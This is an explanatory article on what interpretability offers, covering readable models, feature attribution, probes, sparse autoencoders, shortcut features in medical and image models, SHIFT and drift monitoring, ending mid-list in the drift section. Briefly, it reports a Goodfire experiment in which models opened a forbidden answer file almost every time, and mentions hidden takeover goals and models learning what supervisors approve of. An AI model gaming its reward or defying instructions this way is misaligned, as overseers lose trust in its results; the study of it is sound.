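# Benefits of AI interpretability: human oversight, drift detection and learning from machines

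## What interpretability is and which benefits are claimed for it

Interpretability is the study of how artificial intelligence models reach their outputs, in terms that people can follow. The word also covers the methods and model designs that make this understanding possible. People need interpretability because of how engineers build AI today. Engineers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes these until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that lead, for example, from a medical scan to a diagnosis. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

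Researchers claim three practical benefits for interpretability. It can expose errors that will surface when data change, or that arise because a model has learned the wrong features or goals. It can help people keep control when they work with AI. It can also let people learn things that a machine has found and they have not. People can pursue each of these benefits without understanding the model, by testing its behaviour more, running simple statistics on the data, or showing people the output. Interpretability is therefore useful only to the extent that it adds to the best of these alternatives.

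Barez and colleagues trace interpretability research back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular kinds of neural network could represent. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over several units, which encode features of it that a person would recognise. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the inside of an image network and found that its early layers detected edges and its deeper layers detected more complex patterns. The branch of interpretability that studies internal mechanisms in this way is now called mechanistic interpretability.

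### Models people can read, and models that need explaining

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2018) uses the example of an online shop's product recommender. Such a recommender might estimate the chance that a visitor will buy a raincoat. One design that people can read directly is a list of short rules. With invented numbers, the rules might give a 40% chance if the visitor has bought walking boots and the forecast is rain, 20% with rain alone, 16% with boots alone, and 10% with neither.

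An additive model is another readable design. It gives each feature its own contribution and adds them up:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Anyone can plot and inspect each fᵢ separately. In the shop, the base b would be 10 points, rain would add 10 and boots 6, so a visitor with both would get 26%. The rule list gave 40%. The missing 14 points come from the combination of rain and boots, which a purely additive model cannot express. Designers can add terms for a few pairs of features, but each term makes the model a little harder to read.

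Lipton stresses that designing models to be readable has limits. A rule list with thousands of entries or a linear model with thousands of weights may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. It would therefore be a mistake to read that weight as the effect of the vaccine, even though the model is transparent.

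People can use post-hoc explanations for large neural networks, which have no short list to read. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. It may be a sentence, a picture, or a set of similar past cases ("the model rates this tumour as malignant because it resembles these"). This appeals to builders because they can keep their most accurate model and explain it afterwards. Black-box methods only change the input and record the output, while white-box methods use the model's internals.

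### Feature attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it moved a given prediction. A widely used score is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose an opaque model happens to behave exactly like the shop's rule list. A visitor with boots and a rainy forecast gets 40%, which is 30 points more than a visitor with neither. Now switch the features on one at a time. If rain comes first, it adds 10 points and boots then add 20. If boots come first, they add 6 and rain then adds 24. The Shapley value is the average marginal contribution over all orders, so rain gets 17 points and boots 13, and together they account for the 30. In general, with n features and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are on:

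φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With 30 features there are over 500 million such sets, so practical methods estimate the sum from samples. The scores also depend on what "off" means. The example used a visitor with no boots and no rain, while other methods replace the missing features with values drawn from the data.

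Other methods work on activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Suppose the shop runs a language model over its customers' messages, and an engineer wants to know whether the model registers anger. She records the activations of one layer on a thousand angry messages and a thousand calm ones and trains a linear probe on them. This is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and labels a message angry if the sum is above some threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a direction that corresponds to a property or idea is called a concept vector. If the probe is accurate on new messages, the activations contain information about anger. That doesn't show that the model uses the information, and Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from its presence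 alone. A better test of use is to change the activations along that direction and see whether the model's replies change.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without a list in advance. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a small number of active features, many of which people can label. The motive is a hypothesis known as superposition: a network stores more concepts than it has neurons (its individual computing units) by giving each concept a combination of them. Scott Alexander's lay account, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), fits five concepts into two neurons. Activations of 0.5 and 0 stand for "dog", 1 and 0.5 for "apple". Neither neuron means anything alone, and "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple". To undo such packing, training pushes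 the autoencoder to keep this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

Here x is the original activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and fⱼ is the strength of each feature. λ sets the size of the penalty for active features. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this method to break down the activations of a 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language, Hebrew text and DNA sequences. The labels are people's guesses, based on the texts that activate each feature, and need checking like any other explanation.

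### Why a convincing explanation can be false

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, rather than what sounds plausible. The shop may show "because you bought walking boots" under a raincoat when the model actually responded to the colour of the photograph. Customers would find this explanation convincing, but an engineer can check it by deleting the boots from the visitor's record. If the raincoat stays at the top, the explanation was false.

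The way a method produces explanations can make such errors likely. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to play a game and a second model put the first model's strategy into words. The researchers trained the second model to match human players' explanations. This training rewards explanations that resemble human ones, even if they don't describe what the first model computed.

An accurate explanation can also leave out the part that matters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to output the word "John". It does so both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John.

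### How a model can pass its tests and fail in use

Engineers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the test part shares the peculiarities of the training part. Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model that labels everything orange a basketball would score well on the test pictures.

Such a test misses several ways the shop can go wrong. For example, the shop might train its recommender on British customers and then open a site in Spain, where forecasts are drier and the site sells products that weren't in the training data. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

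Or the customers stay the same and fashion changes, so that a visitor with the same boots and the same rainy forecast now wants an umbrella. Concept drift is the name for a change over time in how the correct answer depends on the inputs. In symbols, the distribution of inputs P(x) may stay as it was while P(y | x), the distribution of the right answer given the input, moves. (The "concept" in this term has nothing to do with concept vectors.)

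Suppose next that during training the shop put a "popular" badge only on goods that were already selling well. The model learns to recommend whatever carries a badge. If the marketing department then starts putting badges on unsold stock, the model recommends that too. The badge was a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicted the answer in the training data but had no lasting connection with it. Real networks also learn shortcut features. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an image model that told woks from frying pans partly by the food around them. Pasting a picture of noodles into the corner of an image fooled it 45% of the time.

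Finally, the shop wants customers who are happy with what they bought, but it trains the model to maximise clicks. The model fills the page with lurid pictures, and people click, buy and send the goods back. This is a mis-specified goal, meaning a training objective, or a goal learned from it, that differs from what the designers wanted. A recent experiment at Goodfire, an American interpretability startup, set up the same problem. The researchers gave models mathematical puzzles along with a file of answers and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded only correct solutions, and Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the models learned to open the file almost every time.

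### The case for understanding, and the case for testing alone

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim gave the best-known argument for interpretability in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They grant that many systems, such as postal code sorters and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, either because errors do little harm or because long use has validated the system. The need arises, they argue, when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that the designers cannot write down everything they want and so have no measure to optimise or test. For example, a clinical system might optimise cholesterol without regard to whether patients will keep taking the drug, and nobody can list in advance every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, such as a sensor's known margin of error, which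 statistics can handle.

An explanation is supposed to help because a person can compare it with requirements that nobody wrote down. The shop's owner never specified "do not push goods that people send back", but would see the fault at once on learning that the scores depend on lurid photographs. This works only if the explanation is faithful and the person recognises the problem when it appears. The argument guarantees neither condition, so we need experiments to find out how often they hold.

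Lipton similarly observes that the usual scores need only predictions and correct answers, so people who ask for an interpretation must want something those scores leave out. But he objects that they want different things: trust, hints about causes, assurance that the model will work in a new setting, extra information for a decision, or evidence of fairness. A method can serve one of these aims and not the others, so calling a model "interpretable" means little unless the paper specifies the aim. For example, seeing similar past cases may help a doctor with a diagnosis without telling her how the model will do in another hospital. Trust is itself ambiguous. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, measured accuracy is enough and interpretability is unnecessary.

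Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker gradually stop as they come to trust it. Shen describes what a person trusts a model to do as a contract that specifies a kind of data, a set of tasks and a standard for success. Trustworthiness is the probability that the model will meet this contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. People can measure that probability directly if they have plenty of the right kind of data. Otherwise, they have to infer it from tests on other data or from proofs about the model's design. In both cases, Shen holds that being able to run the model at will on chosen inputs is necessary and sufficient for trust. Explanations also create a further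 problem, because someone must decide whether to trust them.

This argument works well for the shop, where a weekly count of returned goods would reveal the mis-specified goal without anyone looking inside the recommender. The medical devices support it less than they seem to. The doctor does not understand the electrocardiogram machine, but its manufacturer does, and a pacemaker has one narrow job that patients can check by taking their pulse. A general-purpose language model has no single narrow job and no equally simple check. Shen also concedes that interpretability can work with less data and with contracts that nobody has fully specified, which is the situation Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind. People still disagree about how often they can turn their wishes into something measurable. Shen thinks they should try harder to do so before they look inside the system.

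Both sides can accept that more trust is not always better. Shen recommends calibrating trust rather than maximising it. Lipton points out that it matters which cases a model gets right, because human supervision is still useful if the model errs where people would not. Researchers who study people working with AI measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They also measure complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

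### How readable large networks are in late 2026

For years, most researchers assumed that the neurons of a large network could not be interpreted individually. Their usual example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic, attributed their mixed responses to superposition, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

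On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped produce that evidence, said he had misread it. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the famous neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. It explains other apparent mixtures as neurons extending from one pattern to related ones. One neuron in a language model began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Cammarata and his colleagues also audited Qwen3-32B, a language model whose parameters are public, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles". They tentatively estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

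Cammarata says these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. In 2023, an earlier project of his at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the early language model with 307,200 neurons that the 2023 figure came from. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. That is still a very large change, but the tools and the measure also changed.

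A companion paper of 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supplied measurements from another public model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, however, and the descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

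Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay's definition of a single meaning was too loose and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. According to the Hindustan Times, his main reservation is that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This matters more for ruling out a hidden goal, which requires knowing that nothing is missing, than for finding a shortcut feature, where a partial reading can be enough.

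Later results partly support both views. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which favours Cammarata's view. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related ideas. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for small groups of neurons that are both necessary and sufficient for what a model does with a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of at most 128 neurons passed both tests within at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. Better search methods may raise that figure, but most of the model's behaviour has not yet been traced to a small group of neurons, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

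Researchers also haven't settled why some neurons appear polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that no one has yet measured how much superposition contributes to polysemantic neurons in trained models, so Cammarata's verdict against superposition is premature. The new results also come largely from models with public parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of the techniques to carry over to the large laboratories' closed models, but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

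Neurons that people can interpret are not necessarily better tools, either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally performed better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

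## Finding features that will fail on new data

A held-out test set from the same source as the training data cannot expose a shortcut feature, such as the orange color of basketballs, if that feature still predicts the answer there. Suppose one hospital prints a letter in the corner of its X-rays, and all the sick patients in the data come from that hospital and all the healthy ones from elsewhere. A classifier that responds to the letter can then give the same answer on every image as one that responds to the lungs, in which case any statistic based on their answers would be the same for both.

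An engineer can look for data in which the letter doesn't predict the disease, or she can inspect how the classifier reaches its answers. Testing on new data is a black-box method and often the better one, but someone has to know which data to collect and be able to get them. Inspection is most useful when either of these conditions isn't met. Engineers can also inspect a model before deployment, whereas they can only monitor it for drift once it is in use.

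### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount how it went. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.)

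Another system in the project learned human-readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, which summarises a talk by Caruana, reports that the team showed this rule to doctors. The doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this rule to decide whom to admit would therefore send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

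Learning this rule improves a model's score on a held-out test set, because the asthmatics in the test set also received intensive care. It would also improve the model's score at a second hospital if doctors there treat asthmatics in the same way.

The project's members used logistic regression instead of the neural networks. They knew several ways to repair the asthma error in a network, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs, but they worried more about what else the networks might have learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network could have learned to treat pregnancy as protective.

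Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets and fitted an additive model, which people can both read and edit. Its terms add up as in the shop's model, but the total is in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. A total of s corresponds to p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that all the terms except asthma add up to −2.0 for some patient, which is a risk of 11.9%. An asthma term of −0.8 brings the total to −2.8 and the risk to 5.7%. If the hospital admits everyone above 10%, it sends this patient home. But anyone who looks at the graph for asthma can see that the term has the wrong sign. Without changing the other terms, a doctor can set this one to zero, which restores the 11.9%, or use medical knowledge to set it to +0.5, which gives 18.2%.

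The real model covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and used 46 features and 10 pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857 on the test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Neural networks in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so making the model readable sacrificed little or no accuracy. The model learned the asthma rule again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody in the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again early and aggressive care.

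The graph for heart rate showed a different weakness. Risk was high at very low and very high rates and flat between 40 and 120. On inspection, the data turned out to have no recorded rates in that range, because the hospitals had coded every rate they considered normal as zero. If a hospital entered everyone's true rate, the model would receive values that were absent from its training data.

Black-box testing would probably have exposed the asthma rule inside the neural networks. An engineer can take any model, switch asthma on and off for each patient, and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for all 46 features would take an afternoon, but it would not have ruled out other rules like it. A network may treat any combination of features as special, and there are 1,035 pairs and far more combinations of three or more. The additive model contains only 56 terms, so a reader who has been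 through all of them has seen everything it can do.

Someone who can see what a model has learned still has to judge whether it is a problem. In his 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unedited model correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under existing care. It needs repair only before doctors use it to choose the care. This difference between the uses can't be found in the data. Nor can the data be used to measure how much safer the repaired model is, because they include so few asthmatics who went without intensive treatment. Editing the asthma term may well lower the measured accuracy, and doctors have to accept that loss based on what they know about asthma.

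### Sorting heatmaps to find a "Clever Hans"

An additive model is readable only if its inputs mean something to people. Single pixels don't, so for images researchers usually use feature attribution instead, displayed as a heatmap over the picture. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used heatmaps to look for models that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions.

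Their white-box method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the model's output and passes that score backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides its score among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

In this formula, zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. If a neuron has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive 4 and 2. Each neuron's whole score is divided among its inputs, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

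Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing this. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's score for horse fell sharply, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from car to horse.

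The cutting and pasting is a black-box test, and by itself it would have been enough to prove the fault. The heatmaps told the researchers what to cut. But somebody had to look at the right heatmaps, and a large dataset has too many for that. The team's second contribution, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), reduces the work in four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one common size.
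3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, a standard method that treats the heatmaps as a network of more and less similar items and finds tightly connected groups.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump indicates well-separated groups, and a person then inspects a few examples from each.

The analysis produced four groups for the horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two it relied on source tags, one group containing upright pictures and the other wide ones. The method also revealed a flaw in the deep network, which had looked sound. The software padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this padding, and a different kind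 of padding changed its output strongly. People had already checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem.

The aeroplane case is the best evidence in the paper, because nobody had gone looking for padding. Grouping images by the model's answers would not have separated the pictures with padding from those without it, since both received the same label, but attribution showed that the reasons for the label differed. These examples are all successes, though, so a user cannot work out from them how many shortcuts the method would miss.

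### COVID-19 detectors at a second hospital

Early in the pandemic, researchers published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many of the training sets took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. They call this near worst-case confounding, because any difference between the sources predicts the disease perfectly.

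They rebuilt such a detector, taking the negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays at a single American hospital and the positive ones from 408 images that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. The detector did very well on held-out images from these two sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Detectors trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

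DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the fall in performance. Simpler models did no better. The gap also remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted visible signs in the lungs, so Spanish patients who had tested positive without such signs could not fully explain it.

Heatmaps then suggested what the detectors were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, and the edges of the image. The team also trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed letters and altered the borders.

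Finally, the team tested these suspicions by editing images. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. The rise multiplied the odds by about a million. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, four raised the negative image's log-odds more, and none lowered the positive image's log-odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

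Testing at a second hospital revealed this fault without access to the inside of the model. The explanations identified the cause, which tells developers what to change in the data. They also showed that even the score at the second hospital was too high. Positive and negative patients were positioned differently in both datasets, so a detector could still raise its score in Spain by relying on position. A network could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, which shows only that these clues were available. For position, the shoulder experiment shows that the detectors did respond to it. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of the disease.

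The 2021 published version of the study covered hundreds of models and thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the team works, that a detector may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many.

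Developers can also search the data for shortcuts before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small test models that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a "detective" can separate positive from negative cases better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method takes less work than explaining a model and protects every model trained on the data. But it covers only the properties that have a detective, and it does not show whether a particular model uses a shortcut in the data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* similarly uses statistical and AI tools to pick out suspicious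 images for people to review.

### Models trained without labels

Shortcuts can be harder to notice in unsupervised models, which learn from examples without labels, than in a disease detector, whose score can fall. Unsupervised models often have no agreed correct answers to be scored against, and developers use them as the base for many other systems. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) extends relevance propagation to these models and reports that reliance on shortcuts is widespread among them. A classifier built on one can inherit a shortcut that the model learned before anyone had chosen the classifier's task, so the classifier's developers may search their own labelled data for the cause and not find it.

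An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), measured this fault in models that flag unusual inputs, such as images of damaged products. It compared each model's heatmap with marks that people had made, pixel by pixel, on the real defect. Every model was sometimes right for the wrong reason, but the errors differed between models, so averaging several models reduced the problem and improved the results. Averaging doesn't require understanding any particular shortcut. The measurement, however, works only where people already know what the right reason is, because they have to mark the defects first.

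### When nobody suspects the shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues knew from the start that their data came from mismatched sources. A user who doesn't suspect such a problem is in a weaker position. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested how much explanations help such users. They planted artefacts in image datasets, trained models that verifiably relied on the artefacts, and then applied three types of post-hoc explanation: feature attribution; concept activation, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept vector; and rankings of the training examples that mattered most for a prediction.

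These explanations were ineffective when the user did not know of the artefact in advance, especially if the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also pointed to shortcuts in models that did not use them.

Reliance on blur is difficult to detect. A heatmap shows which parts of an image affect a model's output but not which property of those parts matters, so it highlights the background whether the model relies on blur or on scenery. Concept activation works only for concepts that someone thought to supply. A ranking of training examples may put the blurred pictures at the top, but the viewer still has to notice that they are blurred.

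*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more hopeful result. It rates an explanation method by comparing its output for a model with the shortcut to its output for a model without it, and finds that some methods may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. The two results are compatible because an explanation can contain information about a shortcut that a computer can extract by comparing two models, even if a person looking at one model's heatmaps learns nothing from them. In practice, people rarely have a model without the shortcut to compare against, and if they did, they would use that model instead.

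Some of the methods above avoid the objection, at least in part. The additive model does so most clearly, because it lists all its terms whether or not anyone suspects them. Those terms are the model itself, so there can be no false alarm about what it computes. This approach requires the inputs to be few and meaningful. Clustering heatmaps revealed the padding, which no one had suspected, but the method starts from feature attribution and would probably have the same trouble with blur. Generative networks could in principle make blur visible, because they can redraw an image with a different sharpness. But they only show how two sets of images differ, so researchers must then check that the classifier responds to the difference. Once researchers have a suspicion to test, they can use swapping and pasting to rule out false alarms from any method.

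### Removing a shortcut from inside a language model

Neural networks could get closer to the additive model's advantage if their internal features were as readable as its terms. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a procedure called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). A person reviews the features a classifier uses and deletes those unrelated to the task, without having to identify the shortcut in advance.

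They chose a case as bad as the X-ray data. They took only the male professors and female nurses from a collection of short professional biographies, and trained a linear classifier to predict profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this sample, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well using either one. The procedure then had four steps.

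1. **Find the features that matter.** Sparse autoencoders rewrite the activations as features. For each feature a, the researchers estimate how much worse the classifier would do without it, as IE(a; x) = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x), where m is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If deleting a feature lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, for instance, the effect is 0.41. Computing this exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so they approximate it from gradients. This left 67 features.
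2. **Judge them.** The researchers looked at the texts that activate each feature most and at the words it makes more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Many promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. **Remove the irrelevant ones** by setting them to zero.
4. **Retrain (optional).** The classifier trains again on the same biased data, without the deleted features, to recover any accuracy that the deletion cost.

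The researchers measured the result on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. If a classifier ignores gender, its answers should match gender about 50% of the time. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on whichever of these four groups it handles worst.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
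|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Deleting features produced most of the improvement, and retraining then raised its accuracy on profession to match that of a classifier trained on balanced data. The concept bottleneck, which uses only how closely a text matches a set of concept vectors, did less well. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of balanced labels.

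The last row of the table shows the black-box alternative, ordinary training on balanced data. When such data are available, this works and does slightly better on the worst group. The comparison leaves out another simple test. Anyone who suspects that the classifier relies on gender can replace "she" with "he" in a biography and check whether the prediction changes from nurse to professor. SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody suspects the shortcut, and the experiment is less convincing for these because Marks and colleagues picked the shortcut themselves and also judged the features. Answering Adebayo and colleagues would require giving the 67 features to people who did not know what was wrong with the data. Pronouns are also about the easiest feature to recognise. Judging features would be much harder if a model had learned what its supervisors approve of instead of what they want, a case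 that Marks and colleagues mention as a reason for developing such methods.

The list of features can also be incomplete. The autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and the person judging the features would never see a shortcut in that remainder. An additive model has no such remainder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises researchers to treat graphs of such features as hypotheses about the computation, because the graphs depend on how the autoencoder learned its features. Deleting features and measuring the effect, as SHIFT does, is a reasonable way to test such a hypothesis.

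*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) adapts the method's first step to study how language models learn a task from examples in their prompt, though it does not look for shortcuts. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the example of gender and profession to explain SHIFT.

The row for neurons may be most in need of an update. Marks and colleagues planned to have people judge neurons too, but gave up because almost none of those in Pythia-70M made sense to them. Cammarata audited a far larger model in 2026 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If he is right, engineers could repeat the experiment on the neurons of such a model without training autoencoders. Marks and colleagues name that training as the main obstacle to using their method on larger models.

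## Detecting drift after deployment by monitoring explanations

A model free of shortcut features can still go wrong after deployment because the world has changed since it was trained. The surest way to notice is to compare its predictions with the correct answers, but these often arrive late or never. For example, a bank may wait five years to learn whether a five-year loan is repaid, and it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, therefore distinguishes monitoring after the correct answers have arrived from monitoring before a prediction reaches its users, when engineers usually cannot calculate accuracy.

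When engineers lack correct answers for new data, they can compare it with old data by its inputs, by the model's predictions, or by explanations of how the model reached those predictions. Inputs often change in ways that make no difference to the model. Predictions can keep the same distribution even though the model now reaches them differently. Monitoring explanations is an attempt to avoid both problems. Lundberg and colleagues did this in 2020 by tracking Shapley values over time to find possible bugs in the data fed to a model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Duckworth and colleagues tracked which features mattered to a model of emergency department admissions, looking for drift and for new health risks.

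### The explanation shift detector

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, turned this idea into a statistical test for models that work on tables of data. They define explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of a model's explanations on reference data and their distribution on new data. Their detector has five steps:

1. Train the model f as usual, but keep some data from the same source out of its training, as a reference.
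2. Compute feature attributions for every reference example and every new example. With p features, each example becomes a list of p scores.
3. Mark the reference lists 0 and the new lists 1, and train a second classifier, g, to tell them apart.
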